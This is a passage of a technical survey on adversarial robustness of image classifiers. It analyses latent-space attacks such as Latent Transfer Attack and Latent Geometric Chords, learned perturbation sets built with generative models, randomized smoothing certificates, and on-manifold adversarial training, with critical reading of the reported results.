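$$D(z + \delta) \approx D(z) + J\delta$$

The singular values of J are the factors by which the decoder stretches or shrinks steps in different latent directions. If two directions have singular values of 5 and 0.2, a latent radius of 0.1 allows the image to change by 0.5 in the first direction and 0.02 in the second, measured as L2 distance in pixel space. A circle of codes therefore becomes an ellipse of images 25 times as long as it is wide.

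The attack makes this imbalance worse. Suppose moving the image equally far in either direction raises the classifier's loss equally. The loss still rises 25 times as fast with the first latent coordinate as with the second, because the decoder magnifies the first more. The best latent step of length 0.1 therefore moves the image by almost exactly 0.5 in the first direction and by only 0.0008 in the second. An attacker with a latent budget mostly uses the changes the decoder magnifies, whether or not they are the hardest for people to see.

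The change that a given η allows also depends on the arbitrary scale of the codes. If every code is multiplied by 10 and the decoder first divides its input by 10, every reconstruction stays the same, but η = 0.1 now allows only a tenth of the previous change. A VAE's prior discourages such rescaling but does not fix the scale of each direction. *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) notes that latent distances "lack physical units" and depend on details of the network. Its maps of a VAE's latent space on MNIST show that local distortion varies from place to place, so the same η can allow different amounts of change for two digits even under one model.

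Measurements on trained networks confirm that the choice of model affects how much change a given η allows. *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* (2018) compares the average Jacobians of ten VAEs and ten GANs, all trained on MNIST with codes drawn from the same normal distribution. The GAN generators were considerably more sensitive to their codes than the VAE decoders, so the same η would allow larger changes with a GAN. The ten VAEs were almost indistinguishable from one another, which suggests that the effect of η can at least be repeatable when the architecture and training stay the same. Training settings also matter. In *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023), giving reconstruction more weight during training left more singular values clearly above zero, so a latent ball around a digit would extend in more directions.

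One remedy is to measure the step after decoding. To a first approximation, the squared length of the change in the image is

$$\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \delta^{\top} J^{\top} J\, \delta$$

and an attacker could cap this quantity instead of ‖δ‖. The budget would then have the same meaning for every decoder, but it would be the L2 distance in pixels again, restricted to changes that the decoder can make.

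In *Adversarial Examples by Perturbing High-level Features in Intermediate Decoder Layers*, Čermák and Adam (2022) minimise the distance between the original and altered decoded images while requiring the classifier to be wrong. They make the change partway through the decoder instead of in the code. They explain that even a small change near the code can completely alter what the image means, while a change near the output is almost the same as changing pixels. A layer in between controls features such as the length of a bird's beak or the colour of fur.

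### Two costs of staying on the decoder's output

A latent attack can return only images that the decoder can produce, and the original x is usually not one of them. The difference between the attacked image and the original has two parts:

$$D(z) - x = \underbrace{D(z) - D(E(x))}_{\text{the attack}} + \underbrace{D(E(x)) - x}_{\text{the reconstruction flaw}}$$

The second part is present even when the attacker changes nothing, and its length is the reconstruction error e(x). Čermák and Adam avoid this part by treating the reconstruction as the original, and accept that they can attack only images the decoder can represent. Their test therefore shows how the classifier behaves on reconstructions, which may be blurrier than the photographs it will classify in use.

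The flaw can be large even for a good autoencoder. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, passed 1,000 ImageNet photographs through the VAE of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, without attacking them. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was 25.98 decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{mean squared error})$$

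so a higher PSNR means a closer match, and 25.98 corresponds to a typical error of about 13 brightness levels out of 255. That is already more than the usual L∞ limit of 8. On average, this reconstruction alone counted as a successful attack on 10.2% of the images.

An experimenter can exclude such errors by attacking only images whose reconstructions the classifier labels correctly. Swain and colleagues do not report how accurately classifiers labeled plain reconstructions, so the autoencoder may account for some of the accuracy lost in their strongest results. Their latent attacks cut the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to 8.6%, compared with 62.8% under the best known pixel attacks, and that of another from 70.7% to 66.8%. The pixel attacks also had to obey a pixel limit that the latent attacks did not, so the two sets of figures are for different perturbation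 sets.

The other cost is that the decoder's output has few dimensions, and the part of it near x may contain no image that fools the classifier. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies attacks that may change an input only within a subspace V of the input space X. The success of an attack with an L_p limit of ε turned out to depend on

$$\varepsilon \left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

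For L2, q is 2, so an attack confined to 10 of MNIST's 784 dimensions would need an ε about 9 times as large to succeed as often. For L∞, q is 1, and the factor is about 78.

A simple calculation explains the L2 case. Near x, the loss rises in proportion to how far the attacker moves along its gradient. If V is a random subspace, the gradient's projection onto V is only about √(dim V/dim X) times as long as the full gradient, so the attacker has to move further to raise the loss by the same amount. A well-chosen subspace can contain much more of the gradient. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) points out that many black-box attacks succeed with few queries by searching small subspaces, such as those of smooth patterns. The success of a latent attack therefore depends on both the number of latent coordinates and whether the decoder can make the kinds of change to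 which the classifier is sensitive.

### Latent Transfer Attack

Shaar and colleagues chose a decoder with a large latent space and added a limit on how much the pixels could change. In their *transfer* attack, the attacker has full access to one classifier, the surrogate, makes images that fool it, and submits those images to other classifiers. Ordinary pixel attacks often find fine, noisy patterns that fool the surrogate but have much less effect on networks of a different design. A VAE decoder tends to turn small changes in the latent code into broad, smooth changes in the image, which Shaar and colleagues expected to transfer better.

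The attacker encodes x and then adjusts the code to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell(f(t(D(z))), y)\big] + \lambda\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(|D(z)_i - x_i| - \varepsilon,\; 0\big)$$

The first term raises the surrogate's loss, averaged over random resizings and crops t, so that the attack still works after another system preprocesses the image. The second term is a soft L∞ limit over the n pixel values. It is zero while every value stays within ε = 16/255 of the original, then grows with the average excess. Shaar and colleagues use a penalty because there is no simple way to project onto a pixel limit by changing the code. If the attacker clipped the pixels and encoded the result again, the decoder would not return the clipped image. The search takes 150 steps, with λ = 10 and four random transformations per step. After every tenth step, the attacker slightly blurs the change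 in the code to remove local artefacts.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average success rate over nine classifiers was 89.9%, compared with 83.4% for P2FA, the best rival method. Both averages include ResNet-50 itself, which both methods fooled every time. Without it, they are 88.7% and 81.3%. The table gives the success rate against each of the other eight classifiers, with the best result of any rival method.

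| Target classifier | Type | Latent Transfer Attack | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 92.8% | 98.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | convolutional | 91.4% | 97.8% |
| Inception-V3 | convolutional | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 71.3% | 49.5% |
| PiT-B | transformer | 91.1% | 72.1% |
| Visformer-S | transformer | 92.1% | 86.1% |
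| Swin-T | transformer | 91.4% | 83.4% |

The latent attack did better than its rivals on every transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, but a rival did better on every convolutional target. Since the surrogate was convolutional, this fits the idea that smooth changes carry over better between network designs. Against five defences, the latent attack's success rate averaged 70.8%, compared with 47.9% for the strongest rival. Several of these defences try to remove noise from an image, and a smooth change is hard to distinguish from the picture itself.

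However, the images are visibly altered. Eight participants saw pictures one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified. The table combines their answers with automatic scores for attacks on ResNet-50. DiffAttack is a competing attack based on a diffusion model.

| | Average success | PSNR | Structural similarity | LPIPS | Judged original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 10.2% | 25.98 | 0.84 | 0.118 | not tested |
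| P2FA | 83.4% | 26.92 | 0.76 | 0.232 | 11.5% |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 23.31 | 0.76 | 0.124 | 57.0% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 89.9% | 22.26 | 0.74 | 0.235 | 19.0% |

People judged unaltered photographs to be originals 91.5% of the time. By this test, the latent attack was slightly less noticeable than P2FA, though it had the lowest PSNR of the eight methods Shaar and colleagues compared.

The PSNR also shows that the attack does not keep to its pixel limit. If no value changes by more than 16 levels, the PSNR cannot be lower than

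$$20 \log_{10}(255/16) \approx 24.05$$

The average PSNR of 22.26 is below this and corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels, so many of the images must lie outside the L∞ ball of radius 16/255. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the attack had its highest average success rate, 98.4%, but also its lowest PSNR, 18.75, which corresponds to a typical change of about 29 levels. The best other attack in that comparison succeeded 79.3% of the time with a PSNR of 24.89. Some of the latent attack's advantage may come from making larger changes rather than better ones, and a fair test would have to hold the amount of change equal.

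The penalty is too weak to act as a limit. If every value exceeded the limit by 10 levels, the penalty would be 10 × 10/255, or about 0.4. Lowering the surrogate's confidence in the correct label from 90% to 1% raises the loss by 4.5, so the attacker gains far more by breaking the limit than by respecting it. In the experiments, the success rate stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9% as ε varied from 4/255 to 32/255. Removing the penalty raised it only to 90.3% and lowered the PSNR from 22.26 to 22.06. Blurring the code restrained the attack more. Without blurring, the success rate rose to 98.2% and the PSNR fell to 19.76.

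Reconstruction error would make a stricter penalty hard to satisfy. Even without an attack, reconstructions differ from their originals by about 13 levels on average, and some pixels must differ by more, which already uses up much of the budget of 16.

### Latent Geometric Chords

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, remove the reconstruction flaw with a small change to the last step. Instead of returning the decoded image, the attacker takes the difference between two decoded images and adds it to the original:

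$$x' = x + D(z) - D(E(x))$$

They then clip the pixel values to the allowed range. When z = E(x), the two decoded images cancel, so x' equals x. Details that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, such as fine texture, are missing from both decoded images, so subtracting one from the other leaves those details intact in the original. The *chord* in the name refers to the straight line between two points on the decoder's curved output.

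In the diagonal example, the autoencoder rebuilds x = (0.6, 0.4) as (0.5, 0.5), the nearest point on the diagonal. An ordinary latent attack can return only points on the diagonal, all at least 0.14 from x. The chord attack adds a shift along the diagonal to x itself, so it can reach any point on the line through x parallel to the diagonal, such as (0.61, 0.41).

But those points are all 0.14 from the diagonal, as x was. The altered image no longer lies on the learned manifold, and its parts may not fit together. If the new code moves an edge, the fine detail that the autoencoder missed stays where the old edge was. Khine and colleagues had a version of this problem when they tried to make the classifier give a particular wrong label. They start such attacks from an image of the target class, but adding the original image's leftover detail to the target image's reconstruction spoiled the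 result, so they subtract that detail from the target image before encoding it.

They also claim that chords double the dimension of the search. Their theorem concerns the set of all chords,

$$C = \{D(a) - D(b) : a, b \in \mathbb{R}^k\}$$

C has dimension at most 2k, because two codes of k numbers each determine a chord and a decoder that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor cannot increase the dimension. In an attack on a given image x, however, b is always E(x) and only a varies, so the reachable images are a shifted copy of the decoder's output, with at most k dimensions, as in an ordinary latent attack. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the attacker has more directions to search. The advantage over an ordinary latent attack comes from the shift, which makes the set of reachable images pass through x.

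The attacker sees only the classifier's final label for each submitted image, so gradients are unavailable. The attacker starts with a code whose image fools the classifier, then searches the line from that code to E(x) for a point on the boundary between codes that fool the classifier and codes that don't. The attacker then submits images for random codes near that point, 30 at first and more in later rounds, and uses the labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The next step is to look for a new boundary point on a semicircle whose diameter runs from E(x) to the current one. Every other point on that semicircle is closer to E(x), so the latent distance shrinks with each round.

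The table gives results for attacks on ResNet-50 using 200 ImageNet photographs (200 pairs for targeted attacks). The competing attacks search in pixel space. Identical images would have a structural similarity of 1 and an LPIPS of 0.

| Goal | Queries per image | Structural similarity, chords | LPIPS, chords | Structural similarity, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 1,000 | 0.977 | 0.049 | 0.682 |
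| Any wrong label | 5,000 | 0.996 | 0.017 | 0.860 |
| Any wrong label | 10,000 | 0.997 | 0.015 | 0.940 |
| Chosen label | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.358 | 0.506 |
| Chosen label | 5,000 | 0.906 | 0.144 | 0.581 |
| Chosen label | 10,000 | 0.960 | 0.075 | 0.726 |

The paper's summary gives an LPIPS below 0.01 at 5,000 queries, but its tables show 0.010 to 0.019 across the six classifiers, and only for attacks that accept any wrong label. The changes are still small. At 10,000 queries, such attacks on ResNet-50 had an average L2 distance of 2.38, or about 1.6 levels per pixel value.

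The ranking depends partly on the measure. Against a vision transformer, a pixel attack called CGBA got the L2 distance down to 1.71 after 10,000 queries, while the chord attack got it down to 3.10. The chord attack was slightly ahead on structural similarity, at 0.996 against 0.993. Khine and colleagues treat this as evidence that their images look better, but they had no human judges, and Sen and colleagues found that structural similarity predicts what people notice much less well than L2 does. The chord attack also did better on LPIPS, at 0.010 against 0.019. For attacks aimed at a chosen label, it did best on all three measures after 10,000 queries, often by a wide margin.

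When Khine and colleagues returned D(z) directly, without the correction, the pictures came out blurred and with distorted colours, though they show this only in examples. They also compared their chord attack with Latent-HSJA, which searches the codes of a face generator and returns its output. On a task of identifying people, Latent-HSJA's LPIPS fell from 0.119 at 1,000 queries to 0.053 at 10,000, and the chord attack's fell from 0.073 to 0.003. The chord attack used an autoencoder trained on general photographs, not on faces. An autoencoder that reconstructs faces imperfectly can still supply useful changes if the attacker can leave out its reconstruction errors.

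The choice of autoencoder still affected the results. For targeted attacks on the vision transformer, an autoencoder built on VGG-16 gave an average L2 distance of 6.3 after 10,000 queries, compared with 10.9 for one built on ResNet-50.

### Why pixel distances remain

Both methods search among latent codes, but both rely on pixels for closeness to the original image. Shaar and colleagues include a pixel distance in the objective. Khine and colleagues minimise latent distance during the search, but they start from the original's pixels and judge the result partly by L2 distance. This is partly convention, since the attacks they are compared with work in pixels and a comparison needs a common scale. But a latent distance could not have provided that scale, because a radius of 0.3 in one autoencoder's latent space has no equivalent in another's or in an attack that uses no autoencoder.

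In these methods the autoencoder determines what kinds of change the attacker tries, and the pixel distance indicates how much has changed. An experimenter could turn this division of labour into a definite perturbation set by replacing the soft penalty with a hard cap:

$$S(x) = \{D(z) : \|D(z) - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

This set is empty if the decoder can produce nothing within ε of x, which is a real possibility at 8/255 with the errors that Shaar and colleagues measured. The version with chords,

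$$S(x) = \{x + D(z) - D(E(x)) : \|D(z) - D(E(x))\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

always contains x. Anyone can check the distance without the autoencoder, although checking that the decoder could have made the change still requires it.

Either set lies inside the ordinary L_p ball, so it leaves out the same rotated and shifted images as the ball does, and may still include images whose true label has changed. A perfect search of the ball would find every successful attack in either set, so searching the set cannot reveal a lower worst-case accuracy than searching the ball perfectly. Within a pixel limit, a latent search is useful for finding attacks with few queries, or attacks that also work on other classifiers. To test a model on larger changes that keep the label, the experimenter has to drop the pixel limit and find other evidence about which changes are acceptable.

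## Learning the perturbation set from pairs of examples

Two photographs of the same room under different lamps show a harmless change, because the pixels differ a great deal but the objects stay the same. Wong and Kolter collect many such pairs, each with an original x and an altered version x̃, and train a generator g to turn x into x̃. The perturbation set S(x) contains every image g(z, x) whose latent code z has length at most η.

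An autoencoder trained on single images learns what data look like, so its reconstruction error can be low even when an attack has turned a 3 into an 8. A generator trained on pairs instead learns which changes turn one image into another with the same content. Its training uses no labels, so the changes are harmless only if the people who collected the pairs made sure that both images have the same correct answer.

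### How the generator learns a change

Wong and Kolter use a conditional VAE, which has three networks. The encoder sees both images of a pair and returns a cloud of codes q(z|x, x̃). The decoder receives a code together with the original x and tries to produce x̃. The prior network sees only x and returns the cloud p(z|x), which supplies codes when there is no x̃ to encode. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,\tilde{x})}[\log p(\tilde{x}|z,x)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x,\tilde{x})\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

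Suppose the only change in the pairs is brightness, so that x̃ is x with the same amount t added to every pixel. The decoder already has x, so the code only has to record t, a single number. An ordinary autoencoder would have to fit the whole photograph into its code. Wong and Kolter give this as the reason their images are not blurred as VAE images often are.

The learned set includes a CIFAR-10 photograph brightened by 51 levels, which is far outside the usual L∞ ball, but excludes one with speckle of 2 levels, which is inside the ball.

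The attacker runs PGD on z, as in other latent attacks. In a blog post about the method, Wong and Kolter attack a photograph of a frog until a classifier labels it a cat. The resulting image is a blurred frog, and blur was one of the changes in the training pairs.

### Two tests of a learned set

A learned set might miss real changes or contain unrealistic ones, so Wong and Kolter define two tests, which they apply to pairs that the generator has not seen. The *necessary subset property* requires the set to contain a close approximation of the real altered image. With d for a distance, such as the mean squared error, and a for the largest acceptable error, the condition is

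$$\min_{\|z\| \le \eta} d(g(z,x), \tilde{x}) \le a$$

The left side is the approximation error, and PGD can estimate it by searching for the best code.

A set containing every possible image would pass this test perfectly. The *sufficient likelihood property* therefore requires codes drawn at random from the set to give the real altered image a high probability on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\eta}\big[p(\tilde{x}|z,x)\big] \ge b$$

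Here p_η is the prior cut off at radius η, and b is the lowest acceptable value. The decoder's probability falls as the squared distance between g(z, x) and x̃ grows, so Wong and Kolter report the average distance, which they call the expected approximation error.

Another reported measure, the overapproximation error, is the largest distance from x̃ to any image in the set. A high value can mean that the set contains bad images or only that its harmless changes are varied, and the error alone doesn't show which. For example, if x̃ is a digit turned 45 degrees to the left, a good set also contains the digit turned 45 degrees to the right, and the two are far apart in pixels.

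### What the theorems prove

Wong and Kolter prove that training a conditional VAE well leads to both properties. They assume that all the clouds are normal distributions with independent coordinates, and that training has reached certain thresholds. For a given pair, let A be the average squared error of the decoder over the encoder's cloud, and let the KL divergence in coordinate i be at most K_i/2. Measure codes from the centre of the prior, in units of its spread. Let r be the radius that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution with as many dimensions as the code. The first theorem states that some code z satisfies

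$$\|z\|_2 \le Br + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i} \quad \text{and} \quad \|g(z,x) - \tilde{x}\|_2^2 \le \frac{A}{1-\alpha}$$

where B depends on the K_i and is at least 1.

The proof uses the central part of the encoder's cloud, which contains a share 1 − α of its probability. If every code there had an error above A/(1 − α), that part alone would push the average above A. So at least one code there has an error of at most A/(1 − α), and it lies within r of the cloud's centre, measured in units of the cloud's spread. The KL divergence limits how much wider than the prior the cloud can be, which gives the factor B, and how far its centre can lie from the prior's, which gives the square root.

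The second theorem bounds the expected squared error over the set. For codes drawn from the prior within radius r, this error is at most AH/(1 − α), where H grows exponentially with r and the K_i.

As A and the K_i approach zero, the first theorem guarantees a perfect copy of x̃ within radius r. Wong and Kolter note that VAEs may be unable to reach this limit in practice, because the encoder's cloud only approximates the ideal one. The limit is also out of reach in the brightness example. If the KL divergence is zero, the encoder returns the same cloud for every x̃, so the decoder has no information about t, the amount by which to brighten the image. Both quantities can reach zero together only if each original has exactly one altered version.

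The bounds are also loose for real models. Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 model has about 500 latent coordinates and an average KL divergence of 69.3. With α = 0.5, r is about 22 and the square root is about 12, so the first theorem gives a radius of at least 34, while they use a radius of 28. In the second theorem, H is extremely large for such a model. The theorems explain why this kind of training improves a perturbation set, but measurements are needed to tell whether a particular set is good.

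Neither theorem limits the overapproximation error. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error that is zero everywhere except for a spike of height a on an interval 2/a² wide. With a = 100, the average error is below 0.01, but the maximum is 100. Random sampling would almost never hit such a spike, but an attacker who follows the gradient might find it.

### Choosing the radius

A larger η captures more of the real changes but also lets in more images that correspond to no real change. Wong and Kolter choose the smallest radius that contains the centre of the encoder's cloud for every pair in a validation set:

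$$\eta = \max_{(x,\tilde{x})} \left\| \frac{\mu(x,\tilde{x}) - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \right\|_2$$

Here μ(x, x̃) is the centre of the encoder's cloud, and μ(x) and σ(x) are the centre and spread of the prior's. The most unusual pair determines the result, which is 28 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions, although three quarters of the codes lie within 10.2.

The table gives the errors on test images for four learned sets. The kinds of image differ between rows, so errors can be compared only within a row.

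| Change | η | Approximation error | Expected error | Overapproximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L∞ noise up to 0.3 | 29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Digits, rotated, scaled and moved | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 12 corruptions | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Rooms, changes of lighting | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

Wong and Kolter used the digits because an exact formula for the true set exists, so they could check what the generator had learned. It learned the geometric changes well, with the best code producing an image about five times as close to the real altered digit as an average code did. It learned noise poorly, since the best code was hardly better than an average one. Noise that is independent in every pixel has little structure for a code to describe.

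For the geometric changes, one altered copy of each digit was enough, because more copies did not lower the approximation error. But the decoder in that experiment contained spatial transformers, components designed to rotate, scale and move images, so it did not have to learn this kind of change from scratch.

### Corrupted photographs

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used 12 standard corruptions at their highest severity: snow, frost, fog, four kinds of blur, and digital changes such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. They trained classifiers on the corrupted images, on random samples from the learned set, or on attacks that PGD found within the set. They held back three other corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) to test the classifiers on corruptions not used in training. The last three columns give robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still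 labels correctly under a PGD attack within the learned set.

| Training | Clean | 12 known corruptions | 3 new corruptions | η = 2.7 | η = 3.9 | η = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
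| Adversarial, in the set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞ ball | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

(The paper's text compares 66% with 17.8%, but those figures belong to different radii. At 3.9, the comparison is 66.1% with 37.2%.)

Random sampling accounts for most of the gain in robust accuracy. At radius 10.2, it raises robust accuracy by about 26 percentage points over training on the corrupted images, and adversarial training adds another 12. At radius 3.9, adversarial training adds only about 3 points.

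The robust accuracies are partly circular because the same generator produced the training and test attacks. The accuracies on known and new corruptions don't have this problem, and the learned set improved them by 3 to 5 points over training on the corrupted images. But each new corruption belongs to the same broad family as some of the known ones (Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur), so the new corruptions are a mild test of unfamiliar changes.

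The model trained on an L∞ ball resisted latent attacks better than the model trained on corrupted images, though it labelled far fewer of the known corruptions correctly. This suggests that some attacks in the learned set exploit fine pixel patterns as well as recognisable blur or snow. Wong and Kolter judged by eye that the attacked images still looked like reasonable corruptions. They did not ask people to label the images, so some apparent errors may be on images that nobody could recognise.

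The radius also determines which corruptions the attacker can use. At radius 5, the set includes the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression in the data, but leaves out frost, fog, snow, glass blur and elastic distortion. The results at radii 2.7 and 3.9 therefore provide little evidence about robustness to weather corruptions. Wong and Kolter give no robust accuracy for the full radius of 28.

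The training pairs don't have to include a clean original, though it helps. When Wong and Kolter trained the generator on pairs of corrupted versions of the same photograph, the approximation error rose only from 0.006 to 0.007 by the estimate used for that comparison.

### Certificates from randomised smoothing

Proofs of robustness are one of the main advantages of L_p balls, and a learned set can keep this advantage because it is the image of a ball in latent space. Wong and Kolter apply randomised smoothing, a method that turns a classifier into a majority vote over noisy copies of its input. They add the noise to the code instead of to the pixels:

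1. Draw 10,000 codes from a normal distribution centred at zero with standard deviation σ.
2. Decode each code together with x, and classify the resulting image.
3. Answer with the most common label, and compute a lower confidence bound p on its true share of the votes.

If p is above one half, no latent change shorter than

$$\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the code shifts the whole distribution of noisy codes, and a short shift can take only a limited share of the votes from the winner. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because p comes from a sample.

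With σ = 3.19, the smoothed classifier provably kept the correct label at radius 3.9 for 39.4% of the test images. A certificate at that radius requires p to be at least 0.89. No image received a certificate at radius 10.2. Even a unanimous vote gives p = 0.9993, for which the formula gives just 10.2, so one dissenting vote out of 10,000 rules out that certificate. Wong and Kolter add that at this noise level the random codes lie well beyond 10.2, where the generated corruptions are severe.

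The noise reduced accuracy to 86.7% on clean images and 65.0% on new corruptions. A certificate covers every image this generator can make within the radius, including those PGD would miss, but not real corruptions the generator fails to reproduce.

### Changes of lighting in real scenes

The corruptions in CIFAR-10 come from a computer program. Wong and Kolter also studied changes in lighting, which are hard to program, using photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each taken under 25 lighting conditions. No lighting condition counts as the original, so they trained the generator on random pairs of photographs from the same scene. The classifier had to label every pixel with its material, such as wood, fabric or ceramic.

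| Training | Real lighting changes | Attack, η = 7.35 | Attack, η = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lighting angle | 37.2% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| All real photographs | 45.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Random samples from the set | 41.5% | 35.5% | 24.7% |
| Adversarial, in the set | 41.7% | 39.4% | 35.4% |

Here the learned set did not improve ordinary accuracy. Training on the real photographs gave the best results on real lighting, and training on random samples from the generator did worse on every measure. Only adversarial training improved robust accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on real photographs by 3.5 points. So the gains on CIFAR-10 don't carry over to every kind of data.

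Randomised smoothing certified 12.4% of pixels at radius 7.35, which covers half of the observed lighting changes. At radius 17, which covers all of them, the attacks began to cast dark shadows that hid objects. The correct answer may no longer be visible in those regions, so this radius also admits images that are unfair tests of the classifier.

### Learning from unpaired images

Pairs are often impossible to collect, because nobody can photograph the same street, with the same cars in the same places, on a sunny day and in a blizzard. The method in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) needs only two separate collections, such as traffic signs in clear weather and other traffic signs in snow. It trains a generator G(x, z) so that its outputs have the same distribution as the second collection. In most experiments G is MUNIT, an image-translation system that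 combines autoencoders with GANs. Its encoder separates the content of an image from its conditions, and varying the code for the conditions, z, changes, for example, the amount of snow.

Matching the two collections does not by itself preserve labels. If each collection is half stop signs and half speed limit signs, a generator could swap the two labels when adding snow and still match the second collection perfectly. Without pairs, only the separation of content from conditions discourages such swaps. A paired example rules them out because the generator has to reproduce the same sign in snow.

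Robey and colleagues use G in three training methods. Model-based data augmentation adds randomly generated variations. Model-based robust training draws several variations and keeps those with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training takes gradient steps on z to find variations with a high loss.

They tested the classifiers on altered images that G had not made, which avoids the circularity in Wong and Kolter's robust accuracies. In one experiment, G learned from clear traffic signs and signs at the second of five severity levels, and the test used signs at the fifth. With haze, model-based robust training reached 70.1% accuracy. Training on labelled clear and second-level images reached 47.5%, and adding pixel-based adversarial training raised this to 53.4%. For snow, the three figures were 70.7%, 60.9% and 61.8%.

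A generator can also help with images unlike those it learned from. One trained to change the background colour of MNIST digits raised accuracy on recoloured Japanese characters from 47.9% to 89.1%. On ImageNet, Robey and colleagues trained the generator on ten classes and the classifier on 50 others, and accuracy on brightened images rose from 26.9% to 53.0%. They also report large gains over AugMix, a method that mixes simple hand-written image changes. But AugMix scored about 1% or less on three of the five corruptions, and guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong with those AugMix runs.

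### Later tests and other learned perturbations

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on small images of traffic signs, training each classifier five times. On the heaviest snow, accuracy was 76.1% with random variation, 76.2% with the worst of ten random variations, and 75.8% with gradient search. It was below 70% with pixel-based adversarial training and about 55% with AugMix. Random variation therefore did as well as gradient search without the ten extra gradient steps per batch.

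Gradient search did help in rain. With mild generated rain in training, it reached 70.2% accuracy on the heaviest test rain and random variation reached 66.1%, a statistically significant difference. With severe generated rain in training, the two methods reached only 62.8% and 59.2%, compared with 57.9% for ordinary training. A wider perturbation set can thus give a worse classifier, even on severe test images. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also report that AugMix matched or beat learned variation in earlier tests on brightness and contrast, which are easy to program by hand.

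Other recent generators learn perturbations for a different purpose. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) uses a network that takes an image and its label and returns an average change and a spread for every pixel, so that a classifier can train against random attacks. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) learns a distribution of perturbations to estimate risk when the true distribution is unknown. In one experiment with ten classes, the learned perturbations formed only six clusters, so several classes had similar perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes models of variation already present in the data from generators built to fool a network. A generator built to fool a network learns what harms the classifier, so the experimenter still needs separate evidence that its changes keep the label.

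### When the generator is wrong

A learned set contains only the kinds of change that appear in its training data. A classifier can resist every blur and snow effect that the generator makes and still fail on a rotated picture. Experimenters can add pairs for other kinds of change, but only for those they think of. If a program can already produce the change, as with the CIFAR-10 corruptions, they can instead search the program's settings for an attack, which avoids the generator's errors.

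Wong and Kolter write that people should "rightfully" be suspicious of a set defined by a deep generative model. They argue that a set containing the observed changes gives an upper limit on the loss those changes can cause, since the worst image in the set causes at least as much loss as any observed one. This holds only if the set contains the real images exactly, but it contains only approximations. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 on a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to an L2 distance of about 3.9. This is more than twice the distance from the centre of the usual L∞ ball to a corner, and much smaller changes can fool a classifier. The classifier may therefore correctly label the generator's version of a foggy photograph but mislabel the real one. Testing on real altered images as well would reveal such errors, but only for the images tested.

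## Training classifiers against attacks on a learned manifold

A latent attack can also supply the images for adversarial training. The min-max problem then becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \eta} \ell\big(f_\theta(D(E(x)+\delta)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

For each training image, PGD searches for a small change δ to the image's code that gives a high loss on the decoded image. The developer then adjusts the classifier's weights θ to lower that loss, while keeping the encoder and decoder fixed.

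The aim is *on-manifold robustness*, or resistance to attacks that use only images the decoder can produce. These images lack the speckle that pixel attacks add, so it is not obvious that the training also improves *L_p robustness* (resistance to attacks within an L_p ball) or accuracy on ordinary images.

### Letters from a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues created the FONTS dataset so that they would know the data's true manifold. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Six numbers describe the transformation, and together with the letter and the typeface they determine every pixel. The program that draws the letters is therefore a perfect decoder, and PGD can search the six numbers directly.

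They also used Fashion-MNIST, CelebA (photographs of faces), and the handwritten digits from EMNIST (a larger version of MNIST). For these datasets, they approximated the manifold with VAE-GANs, which are VAEs whose decoder is also the generator of a GAN.

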